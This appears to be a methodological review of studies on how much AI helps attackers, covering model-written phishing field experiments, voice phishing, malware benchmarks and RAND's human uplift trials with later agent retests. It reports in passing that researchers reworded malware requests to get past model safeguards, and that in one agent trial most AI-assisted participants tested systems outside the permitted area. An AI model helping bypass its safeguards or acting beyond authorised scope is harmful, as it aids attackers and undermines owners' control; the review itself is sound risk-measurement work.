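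These participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they still chose to open the link 37% of the time. Few people would knowingly open a phishing link in their own inbox, so the percentages do not predict real click rates. The comparison between the four levels is more reliable because the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. The survey included no legitimate emails, so it did not test whether people could tell them from phishing. It also included no phishing emails written by people, so it did not measure uplift.

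An earlier study, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), did include messages written by people. GPT-4 and a group of students wrote text messages from the same details about each target. Each of 25 volunteers then ranked twelve messages addressed to them, six from each source, and marked the ones they would have clicked. They marked 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'.

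That difference could easily be chance. The results are compatible with the odds of a click being anywhere from 15% lower to 145% higher for GPT-4's messages. The students had only 15 minutes to write up to four messages, but the researchers discarded their weakest ones, and professional scammers might have done better or worse. The study used text messages and asked people whether they would click, so its results are not directly comparable with the suspicion ratings for emails. Still, GPT-4 had no clear lead over people with the same information, which is a reason not to attribute the large gap in the Instagram study to the models alone.

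### Whether generated malware works

Raters can judge malware by reading it, much as they judge emails. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) introduced MalwareBench, a test that put 320 requests for malicious code to 29 models. Its four-level scale runs from irrelevant answers to fully realised malicious code. According to Young and Moody, the models refused 61% of the plain requests on average, and 40% after the researchers reworded them to get past safeguards.

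The researchers compared three automatic graders with human experts on 300 answers. GPT-4o did best, agreeing with the experts about 80% of the time. Many of its errors were small, and agreement rose to about 90% when the researchers merged the lower two rating levels into one and the upper two into another. The other two agreed less than 70% of the time, so the choice of grader could noticeably change a model's score. The previous section described a worse failure, in which an automatic judge counted neatly structured refusals as compliance.

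Reading code is also an unreliable way to tell whether it runs. JAWS-Bench, another test from 2025, checks whether the generated code runs. It covers seven models working as coding agents, with a scaffold that lets them create and edit files. Young and Moody report that when the agents had only a written request, they accepted 61% of requests on average, but only 27% of requests resulted in code that ran from start to finish. Counting every acceptance as a working attack would have given a number more than twice as high as it should be.

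In another part of JAWS-Bench, the agents had to write the missing body of one function in a malicious program spread over several files. They succeeded about 75% of the time, and 32% of the results were ready to use. These rates are higher but probably less worrying, because anyone who already has almost all of a malicious program needs little help to finish it.

Another laboratory test is to scan model-written code with antivirus software, but the results are ambiguous. RedCode, a test from 2024, uses VirusTotal to score the malware that coding agents write. VirusTotal checks each file with many antivirus programs. If they flag a file, that is good evidence that the model produced something harmful, but a victim's antivirus program would also have a good chance of stopping it. A file that no program flags might be malware that evades detection or broken code that does nothing. Researchers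 have to run the file to find out which.

### Why compliance is not uplift

A compliance rate does not show uplift, the extra help a model gives attackers, because it does not account for what they could get without the model. Hazell judged in 2023 that most of the malicious code hackers had obtained from ChatGPT was rudimentary, and almost certainly weaker than code already online. Models now write far better code, so that judgement may no longer hold.

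Some requests are also not clearly malicious or benign. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts a person's files, which could protect their privacy or form part of a ransomware attack. A model that refused to write it would inconvenience people who want privacy and barely slow down attackers, who could find such a script elsewhere.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from their test as moderate, even though the models complied over 90% of the time. They reasoned that the models mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. They would be more concerned if a freely downloadable model without safety training became much more accurate, because beginners might then gain more. They recommend that researchers measure how well attackers manage without AI and compare models with the tools attackers already use. In a compliance test, researchers could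 enter the same requests into a search engine and have the same graders score the results.

A model may still provide uplift when the material it generates is already available, because finding and adapting a script takes time, as does writing a personal email to each of a thousand people. Hazell argues that the cost of tailoring messages once limited spear phishing to the most valuable targets, and that cheap generated messages could make it worthwhile to target many more people. That would be throughput uplift even if each email were no better than one written by a person.

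There is good evidence that malicious emails cost little to generate. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues report a cost of under one cent per email, even with the most expensive model they used. They argue that the main difficulty for attackers is then delivering the emails, which includes getting them past spam filters. Rating unsent emails cannot test this.

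## Simulated phishing: field experiments with real recipients

In a simulated phishing experiment, researchers send deceptive but harmless emails to real inboxes and measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link. Many employers already run such exercises as security training, so researchers can add model-written emails to them. Clicks are better evidence of behaviour than ratings of unsent messages, because recipients are trying to get through their email rather than judge it. But click rates vary widely with who the recipients are and what they have been told. Two prominent experiments with tailored, model-written emails produced rates of 10% and 54%.

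### The Braunschweig experiment

In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, reported an experiment on 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The recipients included researchers, office staff, technicians and working students. The experiment imitated an attacker who has only a list of email addresses and wants to send each person a tailored email without doing the work by hand. The researchers compared four kinds of email:

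- **Tailored, written by models.** Small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, summarised what a web search found for each address. They then wrote an email from a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organiser.
- **Tailored, written by a person.** A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 emails, spending five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing.
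- **Generic, written by a model.** OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted three messages and the researchers chose one, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university.
- **Generic, written by people.** The researchers adapted a password-reset notice from the university's earlier phishing training.

The web search found public information about 4,010 people. The other 3,731 could not be sent tailored emails, so they all received a generic one, half of them in each version. The researchers drew 100 of the 4,010 at random to receive tailored emails written by humans. They split the rest into three groups by the length of the profile the models had produced, and drew 200 people from each group to receive generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received tailored emails written by the models.

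All staff received a briefing a week before the first email. It announced the exercise without giving dates, linked to training material and told people to delete anything suspicious. The emails went out over two weeks from a server that the university had exempted from its spam filter. Anyone who clicked a link reached a page explaining the exercise.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
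|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% of emails sent for the models' tailored emails, but 3.7% and 4.1% of emails delivered for the generic ones. Counting only delivered emails raises the 10.0% to just 10.4%. The choice of denominator matters more for the generic email written by GPT-4o, because a fifth of its copies never arrived. The rate per delivered email is better for judging how recipients behave, and the rate per sent email is better for judging what an attacker gets for the effort.

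The human-written emails did much better than the models' emails, drawing 24 clicks from 99 recipients. The 95% confidence interval, about 17% to 34%, is well above the models' rate. One expert wrote all of these emails, so the result shows what a skilled phisher can do but is weak evidence about an average one. The expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, or about 29 minutes of work per click. The models' emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. For an attacker who could write good emails unaided, the models' contribution was therefore to produce more emails in less time.

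### What to compare the 10% with

According to the paper's abstract, tailoring by language models "almost triples the click rate". But the two groups being compared differed in more than the email they received. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, while 85% of those who received a generic email had none.

Even when both groups got the same generic emails, people with public information clicked more often (32 of 547, or 5.9%) than people without it (112 of 3,106, or 3.6%). A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. One possible reason is that addresses with no trace online include more dormant accounts or people who seldom read their work email. Emails to those addresses were also less likely to arrive.

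The random draw of 200 people from each profile group allows a fairer comparison. This table gives the click rates among delivered emails, with the number delivered:

| Public information | Tailored, by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% of 1,073 | 7.6% of 92 | 3.3% of 91 |
| Medium | 12.1% of 1,062 | 7.2% of 83 | 6.1% of 98 |
| Much | 6.3% of 1,042 | 5.6% of 89 | 5.3% of 94 |
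| All three groups | 10.4% of 3,177 | 6.8% of 264 | 4.9% of 283 |
| None | – | 3.2% of 1,471 | 4.0% of 1,635 |

The benefit of tailoring shrinks considerably once both sides of the comparison have public information. Dividing the click rate of the models' tailored emails by the rate for each possible baseline gives:

| Baseline | Ratio, delivered emails | Ratio, sent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Generic by a model, all recipients | 2.8 | 3.3 |
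| Generic by people, all recipients | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Generic by a model, public information only | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Generic by people, public information only | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The lower ratios come from fairer comparisons, but they rest on few clicks. The ratio of 1.5 depends on 18 clicks in the baseline group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so on that comparison alone, tailoring might have made no difference. The ratio of 2.1 has an interval from 1.2 to 3.5. Pooling the two generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8, with an interval from about 1.2 to 2.5. Tailoring therefore probably raised the click rate, and "almost doubled" is a better summary than "almost tripled".

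Other published ratios also have problems. Czybik and colleagues report a factor of 2.74 as well, and in one place apply it to users with public information. But it seems to be the rate for all tailored emails, including those the expert wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, describes the emails as three times as effective in its opening line and 2.4 times as effective in its first heading.

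Even the fairer comparison does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails also differed in subject. The tailored emails were mostly invitations and proposals from outside academics, while the generic ones were a survey and a password reset. Each generic condition also used only one message, so a different survey or a better password notice might have changed the baseline click rate. Two training campaigns at the same university in 2024 used password-reset emails and got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The 2026 paper's generic rates are therefore somewhat low for that workforce, perhaps because staff had learned to recognise the format.

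The recipients with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of tailored emails, half the rate of the other two groups and barely more than they clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one. Alternatively, people with long public profiles, such as professors, may get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them all. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the assumption that more information about a target always makes an attack more effective.

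### A smaller experiment with a much higher click rate

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported an experiment on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, followed in 2026. The researchers recruited mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, and an automated tool used those details to find more about them online.

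The researchers randomly divided the recruits into four groups. In the control group, which received a reworked spam email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without human help. It was 56% for AI-written emails that people checked and sometimes edited before sending.

These groups were very small. Based on the published percentages, 14 of the 26 people in the fully automated group clicked. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so here it is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26), or about 10 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 73%. Heiding and colleagues use the Wilson method in their chart, which suits small groups better and gives 35% to 71%. For the control group, where 3 of 26 clicked, the Wilson interval is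 4% to 29%.

The intervals leave little doubt that the tailored emails beat the control. They do not establish the better-known finding that automated emails perform "on par" with those of human experts, because the true rates for those two groups could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The comparison with experts is also less direct than it sounds, because everyone in the human-expert group got the same email apart from their name, as Heiding and colleagues explain in the 2024 version. The email invited them to apply for an interdisciplinary research project with a supposedly eminent academic. The experiment therefore compared individually tailored emails with one well-aimed email to a small group of similar people, and the single email did just as well. In Braunschweig, a person who tailored each email beat the models by more than two to one.

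A formatting error also complicates the expert result. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link appeared in an unintended, expanded form, and 72% of those recipients clicked, which leaves 5 clicks among the other 13, or 38%. With numbers this small, the difference may be chance, but the error could have substantially raised the click rate that serves as the human benchmark.

The control email also differed from typical spam. The researchers started from spam in their own inboxes and softened the wording until all the email programs they tried accepted it. The final version mentioned a research seminar, which made it somewhat relevant to people at universities.

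Heiding and colleagues see their result as a clear improvement on the previous year, when models had needed human help to match experts. Czybik and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44% and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. Compared with those figures, the models' rate in the later study was 10 points higher and the human rate was 25 points lower, so most of the gap closed because the human-written emails did worse. That could reflect different emails, different recruits or chance, and it is weak evidence that models improved.

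### Why 54% and 10% do not contradict each other

The two experiments tested different people in different circumstances. Heiding's recruits had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, based on information the recruits had provided, so an unfamiliar email about their own field was close to what they expected. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered and had just received a warning about phishing. Some may have been on holiday or stopped using their accounts, and an unread email counts as a failed phishing attempt.

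The attackers also started with different information. Heiding's tool had each person's affiliation and field, which made it easy to identify someone with a common name, and the researchers rated its profiles accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The Braunschweig models had only an address and the first five search results. They were also much weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both experiments used models well behind the best now available.

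The setting affects every email in an experiment, so the ratio between tailored and untailored click rates should vary less across experiments than the click rates themselves. Heiding's automated emails got 4.7 times as many clicks as the control, but with only three clicks in the control group, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 14. The Braunschweig ratios are at or just above the bottom of that range. Click rates differed between the experiments, but the estimates of how much tailoring helps are compatible, mainly because the smaller experiment measured it so imprecisely.

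Click rates vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of several organisations in which model-written emails that were not personalised got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That is three times the rate for personalised emails in Braunschweig. A click rate is therefore very weak evidence about the model that wrote the email unless a comparison email was sent in the same workplace.

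### Voice phishing

Phone scams have been harder to automate than email scams because each call required a human caller. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether six AI voice systems could replace that caller. They surveyed 4,100 US adults and placed no scam calls. Each participant listened to a recording or read a transcript from one of five scam scenarios, then answered questions about the caller and whether they would comply.

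Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would have complied, according to the researchers' online summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. The story seems to have mattered at least as much as the voice. A cloned voice posing as a sister in distress had the highest rate, 36.1%, but a human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, and messages about a bank card or email account had low rates with every AI voice.

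Participants correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time, but they recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They tended to call any voice artificial, which explains much of the 70% figure.

The survey is closer to the rating studies in the previous section than to a field experiment, because its participants had no money at stake and no one pressing them for an answer. A real caller can respond to doubts, which might raise compliance, and a real victim can hang up or phone the sister, which might lower it. Heiding and colleagues disclose that four of the eight researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the voice systems tested.

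The researchers consider low cost the main danger for now, ahead of any unusual persuasiveness. They estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Recovering the cost of building such a system would take between 226 and 655 days of continuous calling. The profits would disappear if real people complied somewhat less often than survey participants, though cheaper voice systems would increase profits.

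### What happens after the click

Clicking a link rarely does much damage on its own. In a typical attack, the victim must also enter a password or open a file. The attacker must then get past defences such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and find something worth stealing. Neither email experiment tested any of these later steps.

Some people who click a phishing link would probably not go on to enter a password. In a follow-up questionnaire in Braunschweig, respondents who had received the models' tailored emails tended to say they had suspected something was wrong, and gave curiosity as their strongest motive for clicking. Someone who clicks out of curiosity may well close the page when it asks for a password. However, only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the questionnaire, too few for firm conclusions.

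Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate losses from clicks with an economic model. The expected income from an email is *m* × *p* × *q*, where *m* is the money from a successful attack, *p* is the chance of a click and *q* is the chance that a click leads to payment. They found no credible estimate of *q* in the literature, so they instead used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which were 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%, depending on the industry.

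With the paper's payoff of $136, a 54% click rate and the middle value of *q*, each automated email earns about $1.72. The paper assumes that each email takes one minute of human time, at a US wage of $34.55 an hour, and costs another five cents. The attacker then makes a profit of about $66 an hour, but loses $11 an hour with the lowest value of *q*.

The click rate matters just as much. Replacing the 54% with the Braunschweig rate of 10%, and changing nothing else, turns the middle case into a loss of about $18 an hour. An attacker whose alternative was the global average wage of $2.25 an hour would still come out about $14 an hour ahead. The model therefore supports the modest conclusion that automated phishing is more likely to pay where wages are low, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the profits.

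The same model makes human experts look expensive by assuming they spend 30 minutes on every email. In the experiment, the experts wrote one email for the whole group. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared email would not work on a larger and more varied audience. That is plausible, but then the shared email's 54% click rate would not apply to that audience either. Their estimate that AI raises the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times therefore combines the time needed to write individual emails with the click rate of a shared one.

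How much a higher click rate helps an attacker also depends on how many clicks the attacker needs. Czybik and colleagues note that a single compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation. Suppose that one click is enough, that recipients act independently, and that the attacker writes to 100 people. The attacker is then 98% likely to succeed with a 4% click rate and practically certain to with 10%, so tailoring that raises the rate from 4% to 10% would add almost nothing. But if defences stop 49 of every 50 clicks from compromising an account, the chances fall to about 8% and 18%, and the same tailoring more than doubles them.

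A few studies measure outcomes other than clicking a link. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a study of romance scams in which bots persuaded people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for human scammers. Installing an app brings a victim much closer to harm than opening a link does. But a romance scam differs greatly from a single email, so these figures cannot show what recipients in the email experiments would have done after clicking.

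### Deception and consent

Field experiments on phishing work only if the recipients do not know which emails are fake. This conflicts with the usual rule that people should understand and agree to the research they take part in, and researchers have handled the conflict in different ways.

The Braunschweig staff did not give consent and could not opt out, because the university's phishing training was mandatory. Neither institution involved has a review board for research on people, and Czybik and colleagues say the lack of one is common in Europe. Instead, the university's administration and its elected staff council approved the training, and data protection officers at both institutions approved the research. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that no employee could face consequences for clicking, but this also meant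 nobody could withdraw their data afterwards.

Czybik and colleagues defend the lack of consent partly by arguing that staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway. This justifies the generic emails well, but it is a weaker defence of using models to profile some 4,000 employees individually, which ordinary training does not involve. The researchers limited the intrusion by using public information, processing it on their own machines and deleting it after the study.

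Heiding's recruits agreed to take part knowing that they would receive emails based on their details, but they did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. A university review board accepted this deception as necessary, and the researchers explained everything to the participants at the end. The researchers report that no one complained and that several participants were grateful.

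Francia and colleagues chose the survey described in the previous section over a field experiment because sending unannounced emails that named real coworkers would have put those coworkers and their employers at risk without their consent.

These choices affect the results as well as the participants. The advance briefing that the staff council and administration in Braunschweig required probably reduced clicks. The cover story in Heiding's experiment told recruits to expect emails from strangers, which probably increased clicks. Anonymous recording prevented Czybik and colleagues from checking whether age, job or seniority explained who clicked.

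### Whether the Braunschweig figures are lower bounds

Czybik and colleagues argue that real attacks would get higher click rates than their simulated ones. They used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, partly for privacy and partly because their imagined attacker wanted to avoid leaving traces with an AI company. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models. The staff also had regular training and had recently been warned. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people who had received no warning clicked more often.

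These are good reasons to think that 10% underestimates the rate for an unwarned workforce facing a stronger model. But other features of the experiment raised the rate. The emails bypassed the spam filter, people reviewed each one before it was sent, and the researchers chose sender identities to suit a university, where invitations from strangers are normal.

The spam-filter exemption may matter less than it seems, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on it. But they used only a small set of invented senders, and they acknowledge that a filter could have recognised the campaign by those names. In a real attack, one employee who reported an email might have allowed the security team to block many of the rest.

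The argument is weaker for the benefit of tailoring than for the click rate. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring would probably have an even greater effect elsewhere, but a warning could have narrowed or widened the gap between tailored and generic emails. The university's previous training had used password-reset emails much like the generic human-written one, so training and briefing may have suppressed clicks on that email more than on an unfamiliar invitation. In a workplace without such training, generic phishing might get far more clicks and tailoring might add less.

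The researchers also assume, without support from the experiment, that more advanced models could not exceed the expert's 24.2%. The expert had seven minutes per person, while a model has no such limit on how much it reads or how many drafts it discards. Testing whether a model could do better would take another field experiment with a current model, human writers working on equal terms, and a control group of several hundred people drawn from the same population.

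## A trial of people attacking with and without AI

Researchers can measure how much AI helps with the technical parts of an attack by giving two groups of people the same hacking tasks, letting only one group use AI, and comparing how far each gets. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, which published the results in May 2026 and found little clear benefit from AI. A month later, RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved every challenge from the trial almost unaided.

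### Why random assignment measures uplift

A person's uplift is the difference between how well they would do with AI and without it. Researchers cannot observe both, because someone who has already attempted a challenge knows more the second time. They can instead estimate average uplift by subtracting the success rate of a group without AI from that of a group with it.

Comparing the two groups shows the effect of AI only if they would have done equally well without it. If people chose their own group, the more experienced ones might choose AI, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of skill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Statistical tests allow for the differences that remain by chance.

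Testing a model on its own doesn't compare people working with and without AI, so it cannot show uplift. It can also miss some of the help a model gives, because a model that fails alone may still give a person the one hint they were missing. Nor does it capture how people phrase questions badly, misread correct answers or give up.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* describes an earlier uplift study that Meta ran without random assignment. Of the 62 employees who took part, half were experts in offensive security and half had technical jobs in other fields. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change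 in phases completed was statistically significant.

The trial compared each volunteer's hour with AI to their own hour without it, so differences between people mattered less. But everyone took the AI hour second, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that volunteers may have reused techniques from the first hour, which would make the model seem more helpful than it was. If a random half of the volunteers had started with the AI hour, the effects of learning would have roughly cancelled out. The researchers also note that some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and that volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted observers to see them in full. Both problems would make the model seem less helpful than it was.

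Meta describes the uplift as negligible but also says the study could detect only large effects. The results therefore support the weaker conclusion that a 2024 chatbot did not make a large difference within an hour.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts, so the participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. About half had access to AI, and the rest were in control groups without it.

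The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that took them through an entire simulated attack. They had eight hours to work on the challenges, which involved operating on networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models were o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. All worked as chatbots, so participants had to carry out the attacks themselves.

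For both novices and technical participants, most estimates of how much AI helped them complete a whole chain were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and random assignment does not fully prevent bias in them because they cover only the people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would make the figures understate how much time AI saves a given person.

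AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost on every task. Another possible reason is that novices who got stuck early had little chance to benefit from AI later. If the onboarding explanation is right, chatbots would mainly lead more people to get started and fewer to give up. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

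Safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with ordinary safeguards, and an attacker who knew how to get past the refusals might have gained more.

### Why "insignificant" does not mean "no effect"

A difference between the groups with and without AI is statistically insignificant when chance alone could easily have produced one that large. This can happen because AI does not help or because the trial is too small to show that it does.

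Suppose the trial had 40 novices in each group, and 20% completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. These figures are invented to match the 18-point gain. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/40 + 0.38 × 0.62/40), or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 18 ± 19 points, or −1 to 37. This result would not be statistically significant, but it would fit a gain of 30 points as well as a gain of 6.

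A trial would need about 96 novices in each group, more than RAND had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. A gain of 50 points would show up clearly with only 20 people per group.

On the harder chains, completion rates can hardly differ when almost nobody in either group succeeds, so they are weak evidence of whether AI helped people get part of the way. Comparing them can also miss large relative gains. If one novice in a thousand could finish a hard chain without AI, and one in a hundred could with it, AI would have made success ten times as likely. But in a trial with 40 people in each group, probably nobody would finish. Such a gain could matter a great deal in a risk model that covers many thousands of would-be attackers.

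A biology trial from the same year had similar difficulties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so this is a difference of about one person.

One remedy is to score progress on individual steps. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Starting some participants at the hardest step would also produce more data on that step if most people would otherwise get stuck before reaching it.

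The RAND result is still good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable ordinary people to routinely complete the harder chains within eight hours. If they had, even a small trial would have shown it.

### Whether AI helps beginners most

Some tools help less skilled people more than skilled ones, an effect called skill levelling. If AI has this effect on hacking, it would mainly increase the number of capable attackers. If it helps experts more, it would make existing attackers more dangerous but add fewer new ones.

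Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gains for novices may be a sign of skill levelling, though they call the evidence limited. It is even weaker than the evidence for uplift itself, because it compares two gains that are each uncertain. If each of the four groups had about 40 people, the 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

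The gap could also be a ceiling effect. If most technical participants could complete the easiest chain without AI, they had little room to improve. On a harder task, where novices failed even with a chatbot and technical people needed only some help, the technical group might have gained more.

Results from other settings conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to several models outperformed expert baselines on several computer-based biology tests. In hacking, IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes an analysis by the training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a three-day competition with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two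 groups may have differed in other ways, including how hard they tried.

Separating skill at hacking from skill at using AI may help explain why "novices" gain in one study and not in another. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. People who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot for security problems achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Both groups were small, and the participants rated their own expertise.

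### The retest with agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported what happened when RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. RAND used it with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total for all the challenges. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and intervened mainly when a process got stuck. In the original trial, almost nobody completed the harder chains in eight hours.

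The time and cost reported for one model may be too low. Sperisen and colleagues observed it saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. They treat this mainly as a warning that attackers' agents could exploit systems that someone has already broken into. It also means that the second model did not start from the same position as a human participant.

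#### Newer models

The retest used newer models, which worked as agents instead of chatbots and did the hacking in place of a person. The two RAND studies cannot show how much each of these three changes contributed, but other research gives some idea.

Newer models probably account for part of the difference. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Each generation of models outperformed the last when given the same number of tokens. Extra tokens also improved results, without requiring any skill from the person running the model.

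#### Agents in place of chatbots

An agent sees an error immediately and can try again, whereas a chatbot's user has to copy commands into another program and describe the result. Tang and colleagues tested four agent designs, each with three Claude models, on the 17 challenges from their contest. The best combination cost about $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The human teams had their own AI assistant, but poor prompts and missing context often held them back.

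The agent's design made a large difference with strong models and little difference with weak ones, which did badly in every design. The benefit of each therefore seems to depend on the other. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the improvement in RAND's retest came from the model and what percentage from the agent. A newer chatbot might have helped the original participants only modestly, and an agent running an older model might have done little better than those participants did.

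#### The model in place of the person

RAND's trial measured how much AI improved people's results. The retest replaced the people with an AI agent and measured what it could do with minimal supervision. Its results are therefore evidence of the agent's capability, and they show uplift only if novices would get similar results from the same agent.

That seems likely for these challenges, since the prompts required no expertise. But the agents were run by researchers who already knew the challenges. A novice would have to install Claude Code, recognise when it had stopped working and judge whether a claimed success was genuine. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still daunt some non-technical users, but note that chatbots can help.

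The trial's control groups can partly fill the gap. Almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, so an agent that let most novices complete them would clearly be giving them a large uplift, even if the unaided completion rate had risen somewhat since the trial. The old control groups are less useful for the easiest chain, because more people completed it without AI and a modest gain would be harder to tell apart from differences between the participants.

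### A later trial with agents

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese trial from November 2026 that recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use the agent Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated network.

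Experts checked each reported finding against evidence from the test and rated its severity on a five-level scale worth 1 to 8 points.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

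In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. But the best individual score came from someone without AI. This trial was much smaller than RAND's, but the effect was larger. Everyone gained at least some access to the outer part of the network, so most people's results could vary rather than stay at zero. The matching also reduced the differences between the groups.

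Yu and colleagues chose a model that did not often refuse authorised security work, so their participants probably lost less time to safeguards than RAND's. The trials also differed in the participants' experience, the tasks and the scoring, so the larger effect cannot be attributed to agents alone.

All 40 people attacked the same network. The trial is strong evidence that AI helped on that network, but weaker evidence about how much it would help on others. Of the 13 AI users who reached internal systems, 12 first got in through the same application. If that application had been secure, the AI group might have lost most of its advantage. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that no AI user managed to exploit.

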